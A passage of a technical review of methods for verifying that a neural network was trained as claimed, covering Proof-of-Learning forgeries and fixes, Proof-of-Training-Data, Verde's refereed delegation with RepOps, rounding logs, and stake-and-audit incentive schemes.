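*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how to make such a log. The forger has the final weights, knows the verifier's settings, and can alter the training data. It makes invisibly small changes to the images, chosen so that the replayed steps barely move the weights. The log's checkpoints are also close together, so the verifier mistakes the remaining differences for rounding error.

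On CIFAR-10, these logs reproduced more accurately than honest ones and took less time to make when they contained about 1,000 to 6,000 steps. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the fastest successful forgery took about 17 per cent as long as honest training on CIFAR-10, about 38 per cent on CIFAR-100, and about 3 per cent on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The method also worked when the forger and the real trainer used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so comparing the two datasets for doctored copies would not have exposed it.

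Fang, Jia and colleagues (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022) objected that this attack depended on lenient settings. Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 10 per cent. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the search for suitable images failed. They reasonably argue that the verifier should choose these settings. But the original paper suggested saving a checkpoint once an epoch, which gives even longer segments than Zhang and colleagues used.

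Fang and colleagues then found a forgery that exploits the fixed tolerance and that tighter settings do not stop. Suppose a model has one weight and the tolerance is 0.01. An honest log records that the weight moved by 0.300, the replay gives 0.301, and the verifier accepts the difference of 0.001. A forged log records a movement of 0.004, and the verifier accepts it even though the replay gives no movement, because the difference is still below 0.01. A long enough series of such changes can connect any starting weights to any final ones.

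The forger needs the stolen weights but no training data, and does no training. On both CIFAR datasets, the forged logs passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, with errors far below the tolerance of 0.008. Fang and colleagues estimate that the forgery takes at most one forward pass per segment. Honest training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per step, so with 100-step segments the forgery needs at most a third of one per cent as much computation.

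Fang and colleagues propose that the verifier accept a segment only if the difference is smaller than both the claimed change and the replayed one. In the example, the honest step passes because 0.001 is less than 0.300, and the forged step fails because 0.004 is more than zero. The rule rejected their own forgeries and those of Zhang and colleagues, while five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed. By itself, however, it allows large differences in ordinary steps. A claimed change of 0.30 would pass against a replayed change of 0.16, so a verifier would want to keep a fixed limit as well. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule would stop every future forgery.

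### Forgeries that steer the check

Another of Fang and colleagues' attacks exploits how the verifier chooses which segments to replay. A forger who knows that the verifier will replay the five largest updates in each epoch can supply five large, genuine ones and invent the rest with almost no computation. In their experiments, the verifier picked the genuine updates every time.

Jia and colleagues had already noted that a forger who knew Q could get past the check, and suggested raising Q, adding some random replays, or testing the model's accuracy along the way. Random replays with a tight tolerance would work well against this forgery because nearly the whole log is false, but the verifier would still have to check the largest updates to catch a spliced log. Later designs use random audits and impose fines on trainers who fail them.

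### Why nobody can prove the scheme secure

Fang and colleagues conclude that no one can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Part of the difficulty is setting the tolerance. They prove that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, say 99 per cent, there is a smallest tolerance that works. But finding it requires knowing how rounding noise is distributed, which depends on the trainer's hardware and software and changes during training. Even that tolerance might be loose enough for a forger to exploit.

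Sampling is a separate problem, because checking a sample verifies the whole log only if a false step anywhere guarantees a false step in the sample. To choose such a sample, the verifier would have to know which steps reveal errors in the others, and optimisation researchers don't yet know how to identify those steps.

A thief might also reach the stolen weights through genuine training that takes less computation than the original run, leaving no false steps to detect. Simple models such as logistic regression typically have a single best set of weights, so anyone who trains one to completion gets the same weights. Neural networks have many good sets of weights, and nobody knows whether having one of them makes it easier to reach by training.

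Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that producing a genuine training log for a stolen model is at least hard. Independent runs of ResNet-20 ended about 71 units apart, when the weights were only about 55 units from zero. The researchers also started from a different model and tried a training step on each training image in turn. None of these steps brought the weights closer to the stolen ones, so changing the order of the images is unlikely to help. Generating artificial images did not work either. Fang and colleagues believe no current method can produce such a log with less computation than training the model, though they cannot rule one out.

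The argument about tolerance applies only when honest runs differ slightly between machines. Where software makes the results identical to the last bit, as Verde's does, the tolerance can be zero, and any false step fails if the verifier replays it. The verifier can still miss a false step by not replaying it, so exact reproducibility does not solve the sampling problem. A trainer might also still find a genuine route that takes less compute, but this matters mainly in ownership disputes. If the client fixes the program, data, starting weights and batch order, only one log is correct, and the trainer has no other route to look for.

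In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version of Proof-of-Learning that withstands forgers as an unsolved problem.

### Fixing the seed and testing what the model remembers

In response, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed Proof-of-Training-Data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer has to show which data produced the model, for instance to a regulator who has banned certain sources. This is harder than Proof-of-Learning's task because a company with something to hide might pay more for a forgery than training would cost, while a thief would gain nothing by doing so.

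To stop forgers from tailoring data to the weights, Choi and colleagues make the run's random choices depend on the dataset. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice and hashes the result to get a seed. A public random-number generator then uses the seed to produce the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. A forger thus has to settle the entire dataset before it knows what the weights will be at any particular step.

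The trainer can still choose among about 4 billion seeds, which allows it to repeat an experiment honestly, but it can only search for a favourable seed by trying them one by one. Choi and colleagues argue for this defence in theory, assuming that the hash function is perfectly random, and did not test it against the forgeries it is meant to stop.

The verifier also needs evidence that the trainer used the declared data in the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. They score this by subtracting the model's loss on a declared text from its average loss on held-out texts. For example, a loss of 3.20 on held-out texts and 3.12 on a sample from the latest segment gives a score of 0.08. A segment's average score typically peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it and then fades, whereas an invented checkpoint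 lacks this peak.

This test needs only forward passes, so the verifier can practically apply it to every segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks, using 1 per cent of the data, take 1.3 per cent as much computation as training, not counting replays of suspicious segments. In those replays, they measure the error relative to the size of the update, which also blocks Fang and colleagues' attack using tiny steps.

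They tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. The same overfitting appeared in the published checkpoints of the Pythia language models, and was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

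| Deception | What Choi and colleagues simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | A switch to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly |
| Inventing checkpoints | Blends of the fifth checkpoint and a final one | The loss on held-out text looked normal, but the memory peaks were missing |
| Skipping declared data | Leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent | The test distinguished even 5 per cent from none |
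| Adding undeclared data | 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more computer code, in one segment | The memory test showed nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |

To detect skipped data, the verifier looks at how much each text's score rose between two checkpoints. Suppose it marks the range containing the 10 per cent of held-out texts whose scores rose least. The scores of skipped texts should change in the same way as those of held-out texts, so about 10 per cent of skipped texts should fall in this range too. If only 4 per cent of the declared texts do, the trainer skipped at most about 40 per cent of them. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

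### Small amounts of undeclared data

Undeclared data is much harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised texts that the verifier does not know about. It can only look for segments in which the weights moved further than expected, and it may have to replay some segments to find out how much movement to expect. If the trainer skips some declared data to compensate for the extra movement, the test for skipped data may detect the omission.

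Choi and colleagues tested additions as small as 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method therefore cannot detect copyright violations or backdoors. A trainer might also hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, or insert a backdoor by slightly editing the weights. They left these possibilities for later work.

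The method does not cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its data during training, so the trainer cannot hash that data in advance. It also requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, weights and code. This is not a problem for the client, who owns the data and program. But if the company she hired trained on everything she supplied and secretly added a few texts of its own, no declared data would be missing, and the extra change in the weights could be too small to notice.

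## Settling disputes between rival trainers in Verde

A client who suspects a company of adding its own texts to the training data can hire a second company to run the same job. If both follow her program, and their software gives the same result on every machine, they return identical weights. A single extra text in one of the runs would make the hashes of the final weights differ. The client would then know that at least one company departed from the program, but she couldn't tell which, because she lacks the hardware to repeat the run herself.

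Cryptographers have a method for settling such disputes called refereed delegation. Several trainers do the same work, and a referee with little computing power decides between them if they disagree. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published an efficient version for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism build on the same idea. In Verde, Arun and colleagues adapt it to neural networks. Most of these researchers work at Gensyn, which builds a blockchain network for AI.

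If two trainers start with the same weights and finish with different ones, their results must first diverge at some point in between. Verde finds this point in two phases, narrowing the dispute first to one training step and then to one operation within that step. Both trainers accept the results just before that operation, so the referee has to redo only the operation itself.

### Finding the training step

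Suppose the client's run lasts 160,000 steps. Trainer A follows the program, while trainer B secretly changes step 61,237. Both save a checkpoint every 8,000 steps, 20 in all. Their final hashes differ, so the client, acting as referee, asks for the hashes of all the checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 56,000 and differ at step 64,000.

Each trainer then reloads its checkpoint from step 56,000 and repeats the next 8,000 steps, this time taking a hash every 400 steps. The client finds the first mismatch among the new hashes, and the trainers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it in the same way.

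| Round | Steps between hashes | Last match | First mismatch | Steps each trainer repeats for this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 56,000 | 64,000 | None |
| 2 | 400 | 61,200 | 61,600 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 61,220 | 61,240 | 400 |
| 4 | 1 | 61,236 | 61,237 | 20 |

Each trainer has repeated 8,420 steps, or about 5.3 per cent of the run. The share stays at about 5.3 per cent however long the run, because the sum 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on never exceeds 1/19. The client has received 80 hashes, about 2.5 kilobytes, from each trainer. The 2013 method would have compared one checkpoint at a time in a binary search and might have needed 18 rounds. Arun and colleagues prefer to send all the hashes for a round together because there are so few.

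With 100 checkpoints per round instead of 20, the trainers would repeat only about 1 per cent of the run but need five times as much storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 8 billion weights, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take up a few terabytes. Those estimates include only the weights. A trainer that uses Adam also needs the optimiser's averages to resume from a checkpoint, which brings the totals to about 1.9 and 9.6 terabytes.

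### Finding the operation

Repeating even one step is too much for the client, who would have to download a 96-gigabyte checkpoint and hold more than that in memory. The second phase therefore divides the step into individual operations, such as matrix products and weight updates, in a fixed order that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser.

Both trainers repeat step 61,237 and make a record of every operation. Each record names the operation, lists where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, and contains a hash of each input and output. The trainers send the client the hashes of these records in order. She finds the first place where the two lists differ and asks both trainers for the record at that position.

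The hashes from the first phase are the roots of Merkle trees built from these same records, so B cannot change its description of the step in the second phase. Including the full records makes hashing slower. Arun and colleagues measured 15 seconds for an 8-billion-weight model, but that covers only the weights and Adam's averages, while the full format also includes every intermediate result in the step.

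How the client decides depends on where the two records differ.

| What differs | How the referee decides | A form of cheating that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | She compares both records with her own program | Leaving out a layer |
| An input from the training data or the starting checkpoint | She asks for a Merkle proof that the value belongs there | Swapping in a poisoned batch |
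| An input from an earlier operation | She looks it up in that operation's record, which both trainers accept | Altering a number between two operations |
| An output | She carries out the operation herself | Faking a calculation |

Only the last case requires real computation. Suppose the trainers agree that the operation multiplies a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A claims that the bottom right entry of the product is 50, and B claims 51. The client works out 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and B loses. Matrices in practice are much larger, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation needs about a hundredth of the computing resources of the whole model. The referee can also split a large product into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

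The client doesn't need to know in advance which trainer is honest. If A is honest, everything A reports is correct, and so is any result on which B agrees with A. At their first disagreement, B therefore started from correct inputs and claimed a false result. B could send invented hashes in any round, but this would only change where the first disagreement occurs. With more than two trainers, the client settles disputes in pairs, and an honest trainer wins all of its disputes.

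Verde therefore catches the saboteur who alters one step, which random spot-checks almost never do.

### Making every machine round alike

This depends on honest trainers getting exactly the same bits. If A's GPU rounded differently from the client's computer, A could lose a dispute despite having followed the program. Arun and colleagues' library, RepOps, prevents this by fixing the order of floating-point operations. In a matrix product, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order, or many at once, but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order. This slows the GPU when a product has few entries, because it can't split each sum between processors that would otherwise sit idle.

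Gensyn later used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* explains that machines have to match in more than the order of addition. Some chips calculate a × b + c and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 with one rounding but 0 with two, because the product, 1.0201, is first rounded to 1.02. RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes other machines do the same. It also calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work.

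The version of RepOps in the Verde paper gave reproducible results only for programs that ran on a single GPU. For Open-1B, Gensyn's researchers also fixed the order in which GPUs combine their gradients, and numbered the short passages of training data in one sequence. With four GPUs, the first takes passages 0, 4, 8 and so on, and with eight it takes 0, 8, 16. Each training step uses the same passages however many GPUs there are, so an auditor can work through them one at a time on a single machine.

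Everyone also has to use the same version of the software. Gensyn warns users of its current inference software that results from earlier versions may not be reproducible, partly because one update changed the final bits of one operation's output. An honest trainer using the wrong version would appear to have cheated in a dispute, so the client has to specify the version along with the program. An error in the library would not cause a dispute, because every trainer would make the same mistake.

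### What the agreement costs

Arun and colleagues give several figures for how much RepOps slows down large matrix products. They state under 30 per cent in the introduction and 30 to 60 per cent later. In their benchmarks, the overhead settles at about 35 per cent on an NVIDIA T4 and 60 to 70 per cent on an RTX 3090, so the introduction's figure looks optimistic. The overhead is higher for small products, at around 200 per cent for matrices of size 256.

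For whole models, the overhead depends heavily on the GPU. The last column below doubles the computation because two trainers have to do the same job.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Total for two trainers, relative to one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5 times |
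| Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2 times |

Even the most demanding of these takes about a thousandth as much computation as a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the original computation or more. Their comparison uses 32-bit numbers for both the reproducible and the ordinary runs, but trainers commonly use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The table therefore understates the overhead for a client who gives up 16-bit training to use RepOps. The researchers also could not train all the weights of the 8-billion-weight model, because it did not fit on their GPUs.

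Later versions support lower precision. Open-1B's training recipe uses 8-bit integers for part of the arithmetic, and integers add up to the same total in any order.

### Recording which way the numbers rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had already found a way to get identical results from different GPUs without fixing the order of addition. In their paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a client who is suspicious of a finished model asks an auditor to repeat the run. The auditor compares its Merkle tree of checkpoints with the trainer's to find the first mismatch. A judge with modest computing power can then repeat just the segment of training that led to it.

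The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes the difference. It can fail when a result is close to the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers. For example, when rounded to three digits, 1.004999 becomes 1.00 but 1.005001 becomes 1.01. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

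The auditor has to ignore the trainer's rounding direction and round normally when a value isn't close to halfway between two rounded values. Suppose the trainer gets 1.00001 and rounds down to 1.00, while the auditor gets 0.99999. Rounding down would give the auditor 0.999, but ordinary rounding gives the correct 1.00. The log therefore contains three kinds of entry: round up, round down and ignore.

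Srivastava and colleagues tested this on two models and three kinds of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pair of GPUs ended with identical weights. They report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For one training step of a small VGG-11 network, training and auditing took six seconds, compared with 22 minutes for an early version of Kaizen.

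The main drawback is storage. Even after compression, the log takes up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50, slightly more than ResNet-50's own weights. The log for the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would be 7.5 terabytes. Nearly all of it is unnecessary, because the auditor has to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. But the trainer can't tell which ones, because it doesn't know what another GPU will calculate.

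Arun and colleagues cite the GPT-2 log as evidence that the method uses a lot of storage, but they mistakenly say the model has 1.5 billion weights. The log grows with the layers' outputs, so a model of that size would need a much larger log. They also object that nothing guarantees that results from different GPUs will differ only in the extra digits. Srivastava and colleagues based their limits on these differences on measurements, and a new chip could exceed them.

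A dishonest trainer might also falsify the log. When a value is near a rounding halfway point, the auditor accepts rounding in either direction, so a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can choose between two valid results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices are few and that a trainer cannot use them to insert a backdoor of its choosing. But the GPT-2 run had 21 corrections in each of roughly 2,100 steps, or about 45,000 choices, which allow a vast number of combinations. The better argument is that each choice changes only the last digit of a number. In their tests, the differences between GPUs also changed the model less than shuffling the training data did. It is not known whether an attacker could still find a harmful combination.

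*TAO* lets results differ within a set tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. A challenger repeats the computation and finds the first part where its results differ from the provider's by more than that tolerance. The two then narrow the dispute to a single operation by repeatedly dividing that part. If a theoretical limit on rounding error cannot settle the dispute, a small committee votes, so the guarantee may depend on most of the committee being honest. The tests covered running trained models, and TAO added only 0.3 per cent to the response time of one with 8 billion weights.

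Tolerances are harder to use for a long training run because small differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues found that honest runs eventually become almost as far apart as unrelated models. Two honest trainers could not settle a dispute by comparing checkpoints that differ this much. Verde's first phase can cover a whole run only because honest trainers' hashes match at every step.

### When no trainer is honest

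Verde guarantees that the client gets the correct model if at least one of the trainers she hires is honest. If they all return the same incorrect model, there is no dispute and she accepts it. If they are all dishonest but return different models, the referee rejects all but one, and she still gets an incorrect model.

Adding trainers helps only if they fail independently. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being dishonest or hacked, three independent trainers will all fail 1 time in 1,000. But if the risk comes from a data centre that all three rent from, the chance that they all fail is still 1 in 10. Arun and colleagues therefore want a varied market of trainers who are unlikely to collude or depend on the same host.

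In a permissionless network, it is hard to ensure that at least one hired trainer is honest, because one party can pose as many. If an attacker runs 90 per cent of the accounts and the client picks three at random, all three belong to the attacker 73 per cent of the time. To bring this below 1 per cent, she would have to hire 44 trainers and pay each for a run. She would do better to choose two established competitors with separate hardware, as Srivastava and colleagues suggest. Either way, she has to show her data to every trainer she hires.

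Even genuine rivals may agree on a false answer, because a lazy trainer could wait for the other to submit its final hash and then copy it. To prevent this, the client can ask each trainer to submit a hash of its answer, its own name and a secret number combined, and to reveal the answer only after both have submitted.

A saboteur could also bribe the trainers, but he would have to bribe all of them, since any one who refuses can expose the others. Suppose each trainer deposits a stake of $100,000, and one who exposes a rival receives the rival's stake. A trainer gets its fee whether or not it accepts the bribe, so the saboteur has to offer each one more than $100,000. This would deter somebody who wants a cheap model, but perhaps not somebody who wants a backdoor in a bank's software. Verde does not yet include such stakes and rewards. Arun and colleagues leave them to later work and suggest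 BoLD, a protocol for blockchain disputes, as a possible template.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman note in *Refereed Learning* (2026) that protocols with two competing provers often seem to work even if neither is honest on principle, provided their goals are opposed. They point to systems that already use refereed delegation and pay participants for telling the truth. A bribe undermines this defence because it gives both trainers the same goal. Canetti and colleagues also use competing provers to choose the more accurate of two finished models. The client needs to check only one correct answer herself, which is useful if each check requires a laboratory experiment. She would not learn from this comparison how either trainer had produced its model.

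### Delay and the cost of standing by

A dishonest trainer who is bound to lose can still waste the client's time by stalling. TAO gives each party a deadline in every round, and a party that misses it loses that round. Srivastava and colleagues likewise fail a trainer who does not answer in time. Verde needs a similar rule, but its deadlines must leave enough time to repeat training steps. If the 160,000-step run took 30 days, an honest trainer would need 36 hours to repeat 8,000 steps.

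An attacker can prolong the wait by entering under many names, each with a different false result. In the same 30-day example, one dispute takes about 1.6 days, so an honest trainer would need about 24 days to defeat 15 false entries one at a time. If the referee instead ran a knockout tournament, with several disputes at once, it would take four rounds, or just over six days. The attack delays the correct model but cannot replace it with a false one.

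Paying for two full runs every time is wasteful if trainers rarely cheat. A client could instead hire one trainer and accept the result unless somebody objects within a set period, as in TAO. But somebody still has to repeat the job to check the result, and TAO assumes this challenger has about as much computing power as the original provider.

Suppose a repeat run costs $100,000 and 1 run in 100 is false. A challenger who is paid only for exposing false runs needs $10 million for each one to break even. If the threat of exposure makes cheating rarer, the reward has to be higher, or challengers will stop checking. Calling in an auditor only when a model behaves suspiciously, as in Srivastava and colleagues' example, is much cheaper. This works for a model that is obviously undertrained, but a client has no reason to suspect a model with a well-made backdoor.

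### What Gensyn runs in late 2026

Gensyn does not appear to offer Verde's dispute resolution for training as a live service. The current tools in its documentation are for running finished models, passing messages between AI agents, and trading on its market platform, Delphi. The documentation lists Gensyn's earlier training experiments as archived, including RL Swarm, a network for distributed reinforcement learning. According to the documentation, no official swarms are running.

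Gensyn's main product is now what it calls verifiable AI oracles. According to a company filing that Blockworks publishes, people on Delphi trade on the answer to a question, and an AI model decides the outcome by rules fixed in advance. Delphi opened to the public in April 2026. In an earlier test version, people traded on how well AI models would perform. MPost's *Gensyn’s Delphi Debuts As Real-Time Trading Platform For Open-Source AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that Verde verified the scores, so Verde was used there to check the evaluation of models rather than their training.

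The oracles run on Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which uses RepOps to produce the same output on any supported hardware. Each run also produces a receipt containing hashes of the model, the question and the answer. Checking those hashes shows only that the receipt is consistent, and somebody could write a consistent receipt for an invented answer. Ortega, Decker and Boneville's *Introducing REE* tells users to rerun the whole job on their own hardware for real verification. This is practical for a single answer from a model, but not for a training run that the client cannot afford to repeat.

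According to the filing, Gensyn will gradually introduce stakes to penalise dishonest oracle operators. A blockchain referee for training would need further work. Arun and colleagues point out that Ethereum's virtual machine, which runs the blockchain's programs, has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so it could not easily recompute a disputed operation.

Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026) lists "auditable training" among Gensyn's plans for the third quarter of 2026, and Gensyn released Open-1B that September. But Gensyn trained that model itself and relies on volunteers to check it one step at a time. A false step would go unnoticed until someone replayed it, whereas in Verde a second trainer's complete run would let the referee locate it.

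## Random audits and penalties in incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning

Verde can locate a single false step, but the client has to pay for at least two full training runs. The client could instead hire one trainer, have a verifier replay a random sample of its steps, and refuse to pay if any sampled step is false. Some false steps would go undetected. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) accept this as long as no trainer can expect to earn more by cheating than by working honestly, a property they call incentive security.

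### What a random audit detects

By the earlier formula for spot-checks, if k of a run's n steps are false and a verifier replays m steps at random, where m is much smaller than n, the trainer escapes with a probability of about

(1 − k/n)^m.

In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying 1,000 takes about 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

| False steps | Chance that 1,000 replays find one |
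|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

To have a 99 per cent chance of catching a single false step, the verifier would need to replay 99,000 steps, which is nearly the whole run.

### How large a stake has to be

Let R be the trainer's fee and c the cost of doing the job honestly. Cheating saves g of that cost, but with probability p the verifier catches the trainer, who then loses both the fee and a stake S. Honest work earns R − c. Cheating earns (1 − p)R − pS − (c − g) on average. Honesty pays at least as well if

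g ≤ p(R + S).

Suppose the fee is $60, cheating saves $50, and the client checks only one job in 100, so p is 0.01. The fee and stake together must total at least $5,000, so the stake must be at least $4,940. If somebody also offers the trainer $1,000 to tamper with the model, and the trainer keeps it even if caught, cheating is worth $1,050 and the stake must be at least $104,940.

Checking some steps of every job is much more effective against a lazy trainer, because the chance of getting caught, p, rises with the amount of work skipped. Suppose the $50 pays for 100,000 steps and the verifier replays 1,000 of them. Skipping one step saves a twentieth of a cent, but the 1 per cent risk of losing the fee costs the trainer 60 cents on average. Skipping 1,000 steps saves 50 cents and almost certainly forfeits the whole $60. The client can therefore deter skipping without requiring a stake.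 But a trainer who alters one step in return for the $1,000 still has only a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, so deterring that would take a stake of about $99,940.

### Assigned seeds and committed stages

Zhao and colleagues designed their protocol for a blockchain whose miners would train models instead of solving the otherwise useless puzzles that secure Bitcoin. The network gives each trainer a random seed, a hash of the latest block and the trainer's identity. The seed fixes the order of the training examples. A trainer cannot hand in a model that it trained earlier or took from somebody else, because that model was trained on the examples in a different order.

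The trainer divides the run into stages of one or more epochs and publishes a hash of the weights after each stage. Once the trainer has published the hashes, the verifier picks stages at random. The trainer sends the weights from before and after each chosen stage. The verifier compares them with the published hashes, repeats the stage, and checks that it gets the same result. A trainer who fails loses the fee and, in one version of the protocol, a stake.

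The protocol requires an exact match, which blocks the forgeries that exploited the tolerance in the original Proof-of-Learning. But different GPUs can round differently even with a shared seed. Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. This could work because the number of stages is fixed. If there are 1,000 stages and the tolerance is less than a thousandth of the distance to the stolen weights, a forger whose false updates all stay within the tolerance cannot cover that distance. But they ran their experiments on a single computer and did not test this approach. Software such as RepOps would remove the need for a tolerance.

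### Why longer runs need few extra audits

Suppose a trainer does a share ρ of the stages honestly. Let Q(ρ) be its best chance of passing the audit, M the cost of training every stage, and γR the fine for failing. Its expected profit is

u(ρ) = Q(ρ)R − (1 − Q(ρ))γR − ρM.

The protocol is incentive-secure if u(ρ) is less than u(1) for every ρ below 1. This is the earlier condition in its strict form, with p = 1 − Q(ρ), S = γR and g = (1 − ρ)M.

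In the blockchain version, several trainers may race to finish the same task, and only the first gets paid. A trainer who skips stages saves money and also finishes sooner, which raises their chance of winning. Zhao and colleagues' theorem allows for this by assuming a limit on how quickly that chance falls as a trainer does more honest work.

A trainer that has no stake and fakes almost everything loses almost nothing if caught, so the proof keeps the trainer's chance of passing below about 1 in T for a run of T stages. If at least half the stages are false, each further audit by an honest verifier at least halves that chance, so the number of audits needs to grow only with the logarithm of T. For a run of E epochs, verification takes O(log E/E) as much computation as training, a share that shrinks as the run gets longer. A trainer with a stake comparable to the fee loses money when caught,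 however little work it did. A fixed number of audits is then enough for a run of any length, and the share falls to O(1/E).

The table applies the theorems to a case where the fee and the stake are each twice the cost of training, verifiers are honest, and a trainer who does all the work has at least a 37 per cent chance of finishing first.

| Stages in the run | Audits without a stake | Chance of catching one false stage | Audits with a stake | Chance of catching one false stage |
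|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 25 | 0.025% | 2 | 0.002% |

The stake makes verification cheaper by allowing the verifier to check less, which also makes a saboteur's single false stage harder to find.

These shares leave out the computation that losing trainers waste in a race, as well as storage and data transfer, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge are a difficulty for huge models. For the client's model, the two checkpoints for each audited stage, including Adam's averages, take up 192 gigabytes, so 16 audits require about 3 terabytes. The trainer has to keep all 1,000 checkpoints, or 96 terabytes, because it cannot predict which ones the verifier will request. Large language models often see most of their pretraining data only once, so their stages would have to be blocks of steps instead of epochs, but the same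 mathematics applies.

### Why nobody wants to check honest work

The client has no hardware, so she has to pay someone to do the audits. If the audits deter all cheating, a verifier who approves every run without looking at it is always right and saves the cost of checking. But once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena, 2015) described the problem in Ethereum. Miners earned fees for adding transactions to the blockchain but nothing for checking transactions that others had added, and time spent checking left them less time to compete to add the next block. In July 2015, the same problem contributed to a temporary split in Bitcoin's blockchain.

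One remedy is to reward finding errors and penalise false alarms, as *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes. But as with challengers paid to expose false runs, checking pays less as cheating becomes rarer, and Zhao and colleagues show that a reward of any fixed size eventually fails.

They also prove a more general result for verifiers who can report only "pass" or "fail". If checking costs anything, no system of payments can create an equilibrium in which the trainer and the verifiers are all reliably honest. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. When the trainer is honest, a verifier who checks and a lazy one who doesn't both report "pass" and receive the same payment, so the one who checks could always gain by not checking.

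*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes Truebit, a network for general computation that plants a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000. The party doing the task commits to both a right and a wrong answer before a random draw determines which one it shows. A verifier who reports a planted error wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to average at least $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. Clients pay for the jackpots and the rest of the checking through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. Hiring a second trainer, as in Verde, would be much cheaper.

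### Flags that do not harm the model

Planting errors in a training run is harder, because a false stage would spoil every stage after it. Zhao and colleagues instead use harmless variations, which they call flags. At a flagged stage, the trainer uses one of two alternative seeds, which changes the order of the examples but leaves the training just as valid. The trainer commits to a secret list of flags when it submits the run.

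The verifier first repeats a stage with the normal seed. If the result does not match, it tries one of the two alternative seeds, and if that fails too, it assumes that the trainer used the other. It then reports "normal", "flag 1" or "flag 2". With only one kind of flag, the verifier could report a flag after any mismatch without further work.

Suppose repeating a stage costs $1 and a fifth of the stages have flags. A flagged stage takes two attempts, so the verifier's average cost is $1.20 per stage. (Zhao and colleagues' formula gives $1.10, apparently because of an algebra mistake, but their measured running times fit $1.20.) Their recommended reward is a little over $11 for each correctly reported flag. That averages about $2.20 per stage, which leaves the verifier a profit of $1. The penalty for a wrong report is $22. A verifier who reports "normal" every time without checking is wrong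 on a fifth of the stages and loses an average of $4.40 per stage.

Guessing which flag it is after the normal seed fails is not worthwhile either. A guess is wrong half the time, which loses $5.50 on average, while spending another $1 on computation earns the $11 reward.

### What the collusion result assumes

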